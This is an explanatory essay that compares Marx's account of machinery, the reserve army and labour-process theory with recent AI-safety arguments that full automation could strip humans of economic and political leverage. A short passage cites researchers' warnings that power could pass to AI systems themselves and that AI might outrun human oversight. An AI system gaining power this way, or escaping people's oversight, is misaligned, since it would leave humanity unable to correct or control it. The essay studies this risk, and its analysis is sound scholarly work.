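# Automation and the loss of leverage: Marxist accounts of worker power and the AI disempowerment argument

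## The question and the terms it needs

The German philosopher and economist Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that machines weaken the people who work with them, because a machine lets an employer do without any particular worker. Marxists, the theorists and political movements that took up his work, have developed the argument ever since. Since 2024, a second group of writers, most of them concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) safety, has made a similar-sounding argument. They argue that if AI could do all the work that people now do, companies and governments would lose their main practical reason to look after anyone. Readers disagree about whether this extends Marx's argument or is a different argument that shares some of its steps.

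The steps they share are these:

1. People with power treat other people well partly because they need them, to make goods, pay taxes and fight wars.
2. Machines reduce that need.
3. So the people whom the powerful need less end up in a weaker position, unless something other than need protects them.

The word "partly" matters because someone who thinks that need explains only a tenth of decent treatment can accept all three steps without worrying much. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), come close to saying that need explains all of it. They argue that powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies, have two reasons to care about ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those actors' hold on power, by voting or by revolt.

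### Who loses, and to whom

The older, Marxist claim is that machinery under capitalism moves leverage from one group of people, those who live by wages, to another, those who own the machines. Leverage here means the ability to win concessions by withholding something another party needs. Marx wrote that the machine "immediately becomes a competitor of the workman himself". Once it can handle the tool, nobody will pay for the worker's skill with it. But in his account, displaced workers crowd into other trades and pull down wages there, so those trades must still be hiring, and owners must still need workers of some kind.

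The newer claim is wider, and it depends on full substitution, the condition in which machines do every economically useful task at lower cost than people. No economy has met that condition. The argument is that if one did, human beings as such would lose their leverage, and those who gained from the loss need not be human. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an end state in which people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and warns that power may pass to AI systems themselves as well as to a small group of people.

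Drago and Laine, also on the AI side, do not go so far. They expect humans to stay in charge of the powerful actors, at least for a while. Even so, Laine says his main worry is humanity's collective position, not the gap between rich and poor. He objects that many people misread him on this in a note to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay he later reworked for the series.

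A definition from philosophy sharpens the difference. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) calls humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The subjects of a dictator who settled everything on a whim could be wretched without humanity being disenfranchised, because the dictator is human. If a few hundred shareholders owned and controlled every machine and nobody else had any say, Marxists would recognise their own prediction taken to an extreme. Humanity would still not be disenfranchised on Bales's definition, because the shareholders are human too.

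### Capital, wage labour and class

In ordinary economics, capital means the things people make to produce other things, such as factories, data centres and software, and by extension the money that buys them. (Another of Laine's objections was that readers took the word to mean money alone.) Marxists, by contrast, use the word for a relation between people as much as for a piece of equipment. A loom in a cottage is a tool, but it becomes capital when its owner hires people to work it and sells the cloth for more than it cost to make.

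Wage labour, the other side of that relation, is work that someone does for pay with equipment and premises that belong to somebody else. The worker sells labour power, Marx's term for the capacity to work. A machine that makes cloth cheaply lowers the price a self-employed weaver gets for her cloth. A factory weaver sells her time instead, so a machine that does her job leaves her with nothing that the mill owner wants to buy.

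In Marxist theory, class is a person's relation to ownership, whereas in everyday speech it is a matter of income, schooling and accent. By the Marxist definition, a salaried surgeon is a wage labourer, and a café owner with two employees and an overdraft is a small capitalist. Many people fall in between, and Marxists disagree about how to classify them. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares, for example, owns a little capital but cannot yet live on it. The definition matters to the AI argument because fully substituting AI for human labour would leave one class with nothing to sell, while the other would still own its property.

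### The labour share

The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, is the usual measure of how workers are doing relative to owners of capital and land, who receive the rest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US labour share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of the economy, and leaves out government, non-profit bodies and households. Kulveit and colleagues give about 60% for the United States and call it remarkably stable for over a century, but their figure covers the whole economy, so the two are not directly comparable.

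Pay can rise while labor's share falls. Over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, real hourly compensation (wages and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices) rose by 1.0%, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Hours worked also rose, by 0.2%, so employers as a whole were not yet using less labor.

The figure also does not show what caused the decline. *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (Daily Sabah, 2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, among other things, and adds automation and possibly AI as more recent influences. The labour share is also a poor measure of class in the Marxist sense, since a chief executive's salary counts as labour income. One would expect a record low if either claim were right, but it could also occur if both were wrong.

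### Machines that help and machines that replace

A machine can complement a worker by raising her output, or substitute for her by doing her job. Mises Wire, a free-market outlet hostile to Marx, uses Adam Smith's pin factory as its model of a complement. In the factory, a few workers with specialised tools make thousands of pins a day, while one worker without them might struggle to make a few dozen.

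The same invention can help one person and replace another, and a large gain in output per worker does not measure how many people it has replaced. Marx gives two examples from textiles. He supposes that it would have taken 100 million people to spin by hand the cotton that 500,000 people in England spun with machines. The machines had not put 100 million people out of work, because that many spinners had never existed. The power loom, by the figure he uses, did put 800,000 weavers out of work.

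Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Here it means AI that can do most or all economically valuable human work. *We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), uses a stricter definition that can be put into equations. An economy has AGI when, for every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of computing resources ("compute") could reproduce what a person does, even if doing so isn't worth the expense. AGI in this sense can therefore arrive well before AI replaces people in all work, and people may keep some work permanently because nobody would use scarce compute on it.

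For any one kind of work, Restrepo writes in effect

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. The plus sign is the important part. Before AGI, people and machines may combine by multiplication: more machines make each person's work worth more, and if everyone stayed at home nothing would come out. Once AGI exists and compute is plentiful enough to cover all the work on which growth depends, total output approaches a sum, which in simplified form is

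Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, A is the output per unit of compute, and H is all human labour, expressed as an equivalent quantity of compute. If everyone in this economy stopped working, output would drop by A × H and then keep growing.

The labour share can fall even when wages don't. Suppose that all human labour is worth 100 units of compute. When the economy has 100 units of compute, wages make up half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, the same wages make up 1%.

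Restrepo derives this theoretical result for a competitive economy in which compute grows without limit. It shows that wages can hold steady while the labour share falls to zero, but not that those wages would be comfortable. The formula also doesn't specify who owns the compute, which determines whether the other 99% goes to a handful of shareholders or to every citizen.

### Income, bargaining power and political influence

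"Losing ground" can mean losing income, bargaining power or political influence, and writers on both sides conflate these. A person's income is what she has to live on. Her bargaining power is her leverage over an employer, which can come from her position at work (structural power) or from organising with others (associational power). Her political influence is her ability to affect what the government does, through votes and campaigns or, in a dictatorship, through a credible threat of revolt.

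Drago and Laine illustrate bargaining power with a Silicon Valley employee whose company gives her free meals and does her laundry. The company does her laundry because she could leave, not because doing so multiplies revenue.

Now suppose software has begun to do the work of a translator on a ministry's permanent staff. The law protects her salary until she retires, and she can still vote, but no document would arrive late if she and her colleagues went on strike. She has lost her bargaining power while keeping her income and political influence.

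Much of the argument between the two traditions is about how long the translator would keep them. Leverage at work raises pay, money and unions get people a hearing in politics, and votes produce laws like the one that protects her. These connections make it easy for writers to confuse the three. Drago and Laine, for example, write that citizens gain bargaining power through their votes and their economic output, which uses one name for two of them.

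Kulveit and colleagues separate income from economic influence by distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), while their say in the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. A basic income relieves poverty but does little for lost bargaining power. If the government cut the payment, people without work to withhold would have to rely on votes or protest. Bales similarly distinguishes incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, from domination, in which someone else holds illegitimate power over you, which can happen even if you are well fed.

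### Five points of dispute

Both claims, and the case against them, depend on five disputed questions. One can agree with the pessimists on some and not on others.

Predictions that machines would make workers superfluous have a poor record, but writers disagree about whether the reasons they failed still hold. Mises Wire points out that industrial machinery, electricity, computers and the internet made the working class more productive without making it permanently unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may leave them no such work to move into. Some Marxists doubt that AI is such a break. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, treats it as part of an automation of knowledge that began at least as early as the industrial revolution.

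Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling and broad political participation largely as responses by states that needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. If they are correct, rights that arose from this need could weaken once the need is gone. The rival view is that courts, elections and a belief in human dignity, once established, outlast the motives that produced them.

Marxists have usually assumed that owners gain from automation. On the newer view, ownership may offer little protection. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee them closely. A shareholder who cannot follow what the systems do with her company may still legally own it but have little control over it.

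Owners might have a selfish reason to keep paying wages, because wage earners are also customers. Marx observed that machinery changes the workers it displaces "from buyers into non-buyers". If that happened across a whole economy, it could cause a realization crisis, in which firms cannot sell their goods at a profit because buyers lack income. Drago and Laine think the powerful could manage without mass consumer demand, because companies and states would trade land, energy and compute among themselves, and much of the economy could run without human consumers.

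The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can choose a different outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push aside those who insist on keeping people involved. Carried far enough, this expectation becomes technological determinism, the view that technology, or competition to adopt it, fixes the shape of society whatever people choose. Marx, whom critics often call a determinist, wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way employers used machinery rather than the machines themselves. That lesson makes sense only if people could use the same machines in another way. Post-work thinkers, who want automation to free people from having to work for wages, base their programme on the belief that such a choice is possible.

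## Marx on machinery, the reserve army and the fragment on machines

Marx's claim that machines weaken workers depends on his theory of profit. The same theory explains why he thought employers could replace any given worker but could never do without workers altogether.

### Where profit comes from

On this theory, an employer buys labour power by the day and pays roughly what it costs to keep a worker and her family alive and fit for work. But people can produce more in a day than they need to live on. Marx supposes that 66 farm labourers together earn 15 shillings an hour and add 30 shillings of value in that time. They spend half the hour covering their own wages and the other half producing 15 shillings of surplus value, which the employer keeps.

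In Marx's accounting, machines produce no surplus value. A loom adds only its own cost to the cloth, bit by bit as it wears out. Marx agrees that a mill owner with a better loom than his rivals makes more money for a time, because he produces cloth for less while its price still reflects the old looms that most mills use. Once every mill has the new loom, the price drops and the extra profit disappears. The owner's surplus then depends again on how many people he employs and how long each of them works beyond the hours that cover the wage.

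This creates a problem for owners as a group, because machines cut the number of people. If 24 workers each do one hour of surplus labour in a twelve-hour day, their employer gets 24 hours of it. Suppose that machinery lets him manage with two workers. Two people working twelve hours each do 24 hours of labour in total, so they would have to live on nothing to yield the same surplus. Each owner still gains by mechanising before his rivals, so they all do it. (Marx later derived from this a tendency for the rate of profit to fall.)

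Few economists outside the Marxist tradition accept this accounting. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, for example, compute can earn its owner an income with nobody working alongside it. But most of what Marx wrote about the factory depends only on the fact that the machines he knew couldn't run without people to tend them, and not on the theory of value.

### From taking over work to rebuilding it

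Capitalists hired workers long before they introduced machines. Marx called this first stage formal subsumption, where "subsumption" means bringing work under capital's control. For example, a merchant hires weavers and lets them weave as they always have. He owns the yarn and the cloth, but they decide how to do the work, so he gets more out of them mainly by making them work longer. In the later stage, real subsumption, the owner reorganizes the work itself, above all around machines, until nobody can do it the old way.

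Marx traced this change through the tool in *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his 1857–58 notebooks, later published as the *Grundrisse*. When a capitalist first acquires a hand tool, only its economic role changes, and the worker's skill still guides it. A machine has the skill built in, and the worker feeds it, watches it and deals with stoppages. Marx thought most machines originated in the division of labour rather than in a scientific discovery. Employers split a craft into small operations, which became so mechanical that a mechanism could eventually take them over.

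Large workshops came between the cottage and the factory. People in them still worked by hand, but each made only one part of the product. Kautsky, a leading German Marxist of the generation after Marx, writes in his popular summary *The Economic Doctrines of Karl Marx* that these specialists kept some independence. The business could not run without them, and the owner could not replace them overnight. Workers knew this and tried to keep the work as close to handicraft as they could.

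The factory removed that protection. Marx argued that because the machinery sets the pace, one person can take over from another at any time without stopping production. He quotes mill owners telling their workers that a common labourer could learn the job in six months.

### What machines did to people who kept their jobs

Machines cheapened labour power by lowering the price of the goods workers lived on, so a smaller wage could buy the same goods. They also required less strength, so employers could hire women and children, and a man's wage no longer had to support a household. Marx allows that a family of four might together earn more than the father once earned alone, but the employer got four days' labour instead of one.

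Marx argues that labour-saving machines lengthen the working day because the owner wants to recover his outlay quickly. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years produces as much as one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years, and it pays for itself in half the time. The owner is in a hurry because a cheaper or better model may come out and make his own worth less.

After workers' protests pushed Parliament to limit working hours, owners tried to get more work out of each hour. They ran the machines faster and gave each person more of them to mind. In 1863 the MP Ferrand told the House of Commons that one weaver now tended three looms alone, where one weaver and two helpers had once tended two. People could also work harder without any change in the machines. When Robert Gardner cut the day from twelve hours to eleven at his Preston mills in 1844, he got the same output for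 the same cost, and his workers earned as much as before.

Employers also used machines against strikes. Marx's main example is the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that moved its own carriage. Earlier mules had needed a worker's help to do this. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, welcomed the self-acting mule as an invention that would restore order among the working classes. Marx thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to break workers' resistance.

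His evidence for this varies in quality. Ure had reason to boast, and Marx points out that Ure says strikes sped up mechanisation a few pages after saying they slowed it down. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, is a better witness. He told a government commission that he had brought in self-acting machine tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851, had cut his workforce from 1,500 to 750, and had made considerably more profit.

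### The reserve army

People who lose their jobs to machines keep looking for work, which affects the bargaining position of everyone who still has a job. Marx called these people, along with others who are unemployed or underemployed, the reserve army of labour.

Marx begins his chapter on the general law of capitalist accumulation with a case in which capital expands but the mix of machines and labour stays the same. Employers then need proportionally more workers, so the reserve army need not grow and wages can rise. Deville also includes this possibility in *The People's Marx*, his abridgement of *Capital*. With mechanisation, machines and materials take a growing share of each new investment. Owners therefore hire fewer people for each extra pound they invest, and they lay people off when they re-equip an old factory.

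In the chapter on machinery, Marx gives the example of a business that pays each worker £1 a week. The share of its capital spent on wages falls from three-fifths to one-fifth when it mechanises.

| Stage | Weekly capital | Workers employed | Workers the old method would have employed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before machines | £500 | 300 | 300 |
| Machines arrive | £500 | 100 | 300 |
| Business grows | £1,500 | 300 | 900 |
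| Business grows further | £2,000 | 400 | 1,200 |

The business ends up with 100 more workers than it started with, but 800 fewer than the same capital would once have employed. Total employment therefore rises only if capital grows faster than machines replace people.

Marx described factory employment as rising and falling in turn. When technology changed little, owners built more mills of the existing type and hired workers, and then new machines or a slump put people out of work again. His chronicle of the cotton trade after 1815 records a crisis or a depression every few years. It also shows how the reserve army filled up again when it ran low. In 1834, when mills were short of workers, the new Poor Law helped to move farm labourers into the factory districts. During the strikes of 1852, manufacturers threatened to bring in workers from abroad.

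The unemployed compete for jobs and pull wages down in bad times, and their presence limits what workers can demand in good times. Blake writes in *An American Looks at Karl Marx* that the working population creates the new capital by its own efforts, and that this capital makes part of that same population superfluous. He adds that capitalism could not exist without this surplus of people.

Marx's argument that unemployment disciplines workers depends on his argument that machinery reduces the skill their jobs require, because the reserve army can discipline only workers it could replace. An unemployed farm labourer is a threat to a machine minder whose job takes six months to learn, but not to a craftsman with seven years' training.

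### The Fragment on Machines

Marx followed the same process further in his notebooks than in *Capital*, to a point where machines do nearly everything. In the Fragment, the worker steps aside from production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on hours worked than on the state of science and how well industry applies it.

Marx describes machines as knowledge in physical form. They show how far society's general knowledge has become a productive force, and how far the "general intellect" controls the conditions of life. He wrote that phrase in English. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* links it to the March of Intellect, a British campaign for popular education, which the *London Magazine* endorsed in 1828 for the good of the country's "general intellect". Mill owners neither created this knowledge nor pay for it, but they own the machines that contain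 it.

Marx next argues that machinery makes labour time a poor measure of wealth. If one person watches over a plant that makes 10,000 shirts in an hour, the time she works gives almost no indication of how much wealth the plant has produced. Capital still depends on labour time, though, because its profit comes from the unpaid part of the working day. Marx calls capital "the moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing the labour that goods require while treating labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. Eventually, he argues, production for exchange breaks down.

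Disposable time, the hours people have left for their own development, could replace labour time as the measure of wealth. Marx quotes an anonymous pamphleteer who wrote in 1821 that a nation is truly rich when people work six hours a day rather than twelve. Capital makes those free hours possible but keeps turning them into surplus labour. If it frees too much time, it produces more than it can sell at a profit, and work stops. Marx concludes that the mass of workers must take control of their own surplus labour.

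Marx's account can be read as one of domination or of liberation. Science acts on the worker through the machine as "an alien power", and the most advanced machinery makes him work longer than people did with the crudest tools. But capital also "quite unintentionally" reduces human effort to a minimum, which Marx calls the condition of workers' emancipation. The two readings are compatible because he separates machines from capital. Machines would still be useful if they stopped being anyone's capital, and their usefulness doesn't show that capitalist ownership is the best arrangement for using them. The same machines that dominate workers under wage labour could therefore help free them once workers had taken them over.

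Marx says little in the Fragment about how watchmen would acquire the power to take anything over, though he gives one hint. As machinery grows, he notes, each stoppage costs its owner more, because an idle machine loses value without passing any on to a product. A few people who could halt a very large plant might therefore have more leverage than a crowd of hand spinners had, provided the owner could not quickly replace them.

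Several scholars think Marx abandoned the argument. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, calls it a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*, and Marques (2022), in *Intelecto geral*, agrees. *Marx against Marx* argues that the passage is mainly about fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, and is out of step with the rest of his thought. The machinery chapter of *Capital* partly supports these readings. There the shrinking role of labour leads to longer hours, harder work and new industries, and Marx predicts no breakdown of production for exchange. Even in the Fragment he calls direct labour "indispensable", though subordinate. He was describing very advanced automation that is still some way short of full substitution.

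### Ricardo's worry and Liu's comparison

The English economist David Ricardo had already asked whether machines could leave workers permanently without jobs. He first believed machinery would help them but later changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), think the effect of automation on textile workers probably persuaded him. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades.

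Ricardo's reasoning depends on distinguishing net income, which is profit and rent, from gross income, which also includes wages. Suppose a farm yields £100, of which £80 goes to wages and £20 is profit. With a machine and half the workers, it yields £70 after the cost of the machine, of which £40 goes to wages and £30 is profit. The owner gains £10, but the country's gross income falls by £30. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) explains that Ricardo saw nothing that would oblige the owner to spend his gain on hiring the people he had dismissed. He might hire them as servants, or the state might employ them in a war. Ricardo therefore thought workers had good reason to prefer that the rich spend their money on servants rather than on fine clothes or furniture.

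Liu, a sociologist, finds that Ricardo considered technological unemployment within capitalism "very likely", while Marx considered it "unlikely". On Liu's reading of Marx, displaced workers become so cheap that some employer will hire them, and cheap labour gives employers less reason to buy machines. Profit also depends on wage labour, so capitalists as a whole have to keep employing people.

Much in the machinery chapter supports him. Marx reports that the English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because the men who broke stones by hand cost less. Some boat owners still used women instead of horses to haul canal boats. All the textile factories in the United Kingdom employed 354,684 people in 1835, and by 1861 there were 230,654 power-loom weavers alone. Displaced people also went into domestic service, much as Ricardo had imagined. By Marx's count, England and Wales had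 1,208,648 servants in 1861, slightly more than all the workers in textile factories and mines combined.

But Marx also attacked economists who argued that a machine which displaces workers frees enough capital to employ them again. Mainstream economists still make a similar argument, according to Moraitis in *Secular Immiseration*. Marx replies with the example of a carpet factory that spends £3,000 a year on 100 workers. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine, so none of that money is available to hire anyone. The dismissed workers can find new jobs only if somebody else invests new capital. Meanwhile they buy less, so people who make food and clothing may lose their jobs too.

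Marx also rejects the consolation that the suffering is temporary. Machinery keeps moving into new trades, so its "temporary effect is really permanent". Spinning machines at first made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers had full work and higher earnings, but then the power loom took their trade. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for people or enough extra hiring in related industries. The weavers gained from extra hiring until weaving was mechanised too.

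Whether Liu is right depends on what technological unemployment means, and economists have defined it in different ways, as Küsters and Schneider (2025) point out in *What is Technological Unemployment*. If it means that particular people lose their livelihoods to machines and never recover them, Marx thought it was common. It could also mean a permanent pool of unemployed people, which Marx thought capitalism could not work without and which, under his general law, grows as wealth grows. Liu's "unlikely" describes Marx's view only if the term means an economy in which most people have no work. Liu quotes a passage from Marx's manuscript *Theories of Surplus Value* that also separates the fate of displaced workers from the long-run demand for labour. Marx accepts there that displaced labour finds an opening in the long run, but says that this does more for those who come after the displaced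 workers than for the displaced themselves.

Liu's reading of Ricardo is less clear-cut than the label "very likely" suggests, because Liu also describes the forces that create new jobs in Ricardo's theory as strong in the summary table. Ricardo and Marx may have disagreed less about how many people would be out of work than about why employers would keep hiring. In Ricardo's theory owners hire if they want servants, whereas in Marx's they have to hire because their profits come from other people's labour.

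### Why the dependence matters

For Marx, this need for workers also matters politically. Machinery gathers people to work as a group, and a large group can stop production even if each member is easy to replace. Marx quotes the cotton magnate Ashworth complaining that a labourer who puts down his spade idles eighteen pence of capital, while a worker who leaves the mill idles £100,000. Ashworth was exaggerating, since a mill could usually replace one worker, though not so easily all of them at once. Marx credits working-class revolt with forcing Parliament to shorten the working day, and in the Fragment he expects workers eventually to take over production itself.

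Marx's conclusion that capital can't do without workers could rest on either of two reasons. The first is his theory of value, which holds that only living labour creates surplus value, so an economy without workers would produce none and would not be capitalist in his sense. This reason only works for those who accept the theory. The second is the practical reason that machines need people to run and repair them. This was true of every machine Marx saw, but it depends on the technology, and full substitution would by definition end it. Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues, ask what happens when the practical reason fails.

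In *Capital*, the hand-loom weavers come closest to that situation after the power loom arrives. If they had stopped work, the factory owners would have had less competition. Marx describes their trade dying out over several decades, until 1838. Many starved, and others and their families lived on twopence-halfpenny a day.

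## Labour-process theory and machines as a means of controlling work

An employment contract fixes the wage and the hours but not how much the worker does in them. An employer who has bought labour power still has to get the work out of a person who may have good reasons to go slowly. Labour-process theory, which grew out of Marx's chapters on the factory, studies how employers deal with this problem, including by choosing some machines over others.

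Control over how work is done can matter a lot even without new machinery. The American engineer Frederick Taylor claimed that at Bethlehem Steel in 1899 he got men to load 47 tons of pig iron a day instead of 12½, and that their daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. By his figures, output per man almost quadrupled while pay rose by about 60%, though historians have since found that he embellished the story.

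### Braverman on planning and doing

Harry Braverman worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and sheet-metal worker before he ran a socialist publishing house, according to Links' *The raw material of exploitation*. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that Taylor had stated openly what managers under capitalism generally try to do.

Pasquinelli summarises the principles that Braverman found in Taylor. Managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They move planning out of the workshop, so that some people decide how to do a job and others carry it out. They then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step, for instance by giving every worker written instructions a day ahead.

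Splitting work up in this way also makes it cheaper. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who designed mechanical computers, had pointed this out, and Braverman called it the Babbage principle. Suppose a job takes two hours of work that needs a machinist at $40 an hour and eight hours that someone at $15 an hour could do. If the machinist does all of it, the labour costs $400. If the employer splits the job, it costs $200. The shop then needs a fifth as many machinist hours, and the person who does the easy part is easy to replace. Braverman thought this deskilling was happening in offices as well as factories.

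Critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this charge in his introduction. A more serious difficulty is that new skilled jobs, such as writing the instructions and repairing the machines, appear while old ones lose their skill. Braverman can therefore be right about what happens to a machinist's job but wrong about the average skill of the whole workforce. In *Marx machines and skill*, Adler reports a reading in which Marx himself had two accounts, one of deskilling and class polarisation and another that was more complex.

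### Two ways to automate a lathe

The historian David Noble tested the argument on one technology, automatic machine tools. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. In the 1940s skilled machinists guided them with cranks and levers and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. Shops used these tools to make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version had to be able to switch between jobs. The difficult part was getting the instructions for each job onto a tape.

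In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) describes two solutions. General Electric (GE), the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed the first, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced copies of the part. Because the tape recorded a machinist at work, the shop still needed his skill.

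Numerical control took the instructions from a drawing instead. A programmer turned the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool along as many as five axes, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and subcontracted the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose engineers demonstrated a working machine in 1952. In theory, the operator only had to load the metal and press the buttons.

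Numerical control won, and Noble concedes that there were good technical and financial reasons. The Air Force wanted complex parts that neither record-playback nor manual methods could produce. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut. Above all, the Air Force spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959, and from 1955 it bought more than 100 machines for its contractors' factories. It also backed a programming language that needed large computers and mathematically trained staff, which put the technology out of reach of most small firms.

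Noble argues that these reasons don't fully explain why manufacturers dropped record-playback. It suited small shops, needed no programmers, and was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, like numerical control. But when GE demonstrated it, potential customers showed little interest. One asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted without arguing. Another said that record-playback let the machinist control the machine's speed, and so the output.

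Managers had a reason to care about this. Machinists on piece rates held back output, a practice managers called pacing, partly because finishing too quickly invited a cut in the rate. In 1946, machinists at GE's Schenectady plant led the biggest strike in the company's history, and GE secretly began its automation project soon afterwards. Parsons also hid his project from the union in his shop. Noble supports his view of the alternative with a 1968 British study, which found that machinists kept their old pay scale and their control over the whole machining process where shops used record-playback or a similar system.

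Much of this evidence comes from interviews that Noble conducted decades after the events. It shows convincingly that managers wanted control and saw numerical control as a way to get it, but given how much the Air Force was spending, it doesn't show that record-playback would have won if managers hadn't cared about control. Noble says he stresses control because it is what other accounts most often leave out.

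### What happened on the shop floor

Many firms at first put unskilled people on the new machines, and soon regretted it. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody had to keep correcting the cut. A crash could wreck a very expensive machine. Operators also found that they could use the dial for these corrections to slow the machine down, and in some shops they set it uniformly to 70 or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then found that they couldn't produce good parts.

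Noble thought Braverman had tended to infer the results of numerical control from managers' intentions. Managers had meant to move skill into the office, but much of it stayed on the shop floor because production depended on it.

Noble also compared two plants that used the same type of computerised tools. GE did not let operators at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, edit programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely rewrote them, and a programmer there told Noble that the operator knew best. The Norwegian metalworkers' union was powerful and had hired its own computer researchers in 1971. It had also created a new post, the "data shop steward", to examine each system that management proposed. American managers put up with worse parts and longer stoppages to keep programming away from operators. This is hard to explain if they cared only about output,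 unless they expected operators who could program to use that power to work less.

### Objections to Noble's account

In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die systems company, argued that Noble had studied an unusual case. Aerospace firms separated programming from cutting, but Kuttner said about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist usually did both. He considered this the opposite of deskilling. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book *Forces of Production*, replied that a 1983 industry survey found that 60% of the machines were in plants with more than 100 employees. He agreed that small shops were catching up as prices fell, and that Kuttner's description might fit more of the industry later.

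Developments in Japan are also awkward for Noble. Japanese firms designed the first computerised machine tools for wide commercial use in the late 1960s, according to Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2025), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing*. Their machines were cheaper and less precise than the American ones and suited the smaller manufacturers in their home market. This supports his claim that the Air Force shaped the American design. But the Japanese also chose numerical control, without the Air Force or GE's strikes, which suggests that the technology had advantages of its own. (Japanese employers may of course have wanted control too.)

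Boustan and colleagues also measured how the machines affected employment. They took the types of tool each American metal industry had in 1958, then used foreign exports to track how quickly each type became computerised. By 1990 computerised tools made up as much as 40% of the value of tools in some industries, such as aircraft, but only 25% in motor vehicles. Between 1970 and 2007, output per worker rose in the more exposed industries, while production jobs and the labour share fell. Demand shifted from people with a high-school education or less to college graduates.

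The job losses were concentrated among workers outside unions. Unionised firms may have bought the machines later, or shed people more slowly. Either way, the result fits Noble's view that a machine's effects depend partly on the power of the workers who use it. Earlier research cited by Boustan and colleagues is divided on skill. One study found that shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, while another found that firms with computerised tools asked more of newly hired operators. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited firms in the 1980s and found that programmable machines made maintenance work more challenging and spot welding less physically taxing.

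### Replies to Braverman

Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that managers don't always gain control by deskilling work. He contrasted Taylor's method, which he called direct control, with responsible autonomy, in which managers give workers some freedom and status in the hope that they will use their judgement for the firm. Close supervision works badly on people who are hard to replace or well organised. Friedman, who studied the car industry in Coventry, thought firms tended to give these "central" workers autonomy and to use direct control on "peripheral" workers, whom they could lay off in a slump.

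Braverman had deliberately left workers' resistance out of his book, but Richard Edwards put it at the centre of *Contested Terrain* (1979). In this history of American workplaces, each method of control provokes opposition, which leads employers to try a new one. In small firms the boss gave orders in person. Large manufacturers used machinery to set the pace, most famously on the assembly line, but this made workers' tasks so interdependent that a small group could stop a whole plant. Many large firms then turned to written rules, job grades and promotion ladders, which made the company's authority look impersonal and gave workers a reason to stay.

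Michael Burawoy, who took a job as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago in 1974, asked instead why his workmates, and soon he himself, worked as hard as they did. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he answers that they had turned the piece rates into a game, which they called "making out". Playing it well made a dull shift pass and won respect, but playing also led operators to accept the game's rules and to direct their anger at colleagues who were slow to bring their materials. The sociologist Donald Roy had found pacing at the same plant in the 1940s, and the work still depended on the operators' cooperation when Burawoy was there. In a passage Noble quotes, Burawoy concluded that in a machine shop workers' relationship to their machines "rules out coercion as a means of extracting surplus".

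By 1990 these replies had left little of Braverman's general law of deskilling. Paul Thompson, a British sociologist of work, tried to state what remained and called it the core theory. It makes four claims:

1. Work deserves special attention because capital gets its surplus there.
2. Competition forces employers to keep changing how people work.
3. Employers need some system of control, because buying labour power on the market does not by itself produce the work.
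4. The interests of employers and workers conflict at bottom, although the two sides also have to cooperate.

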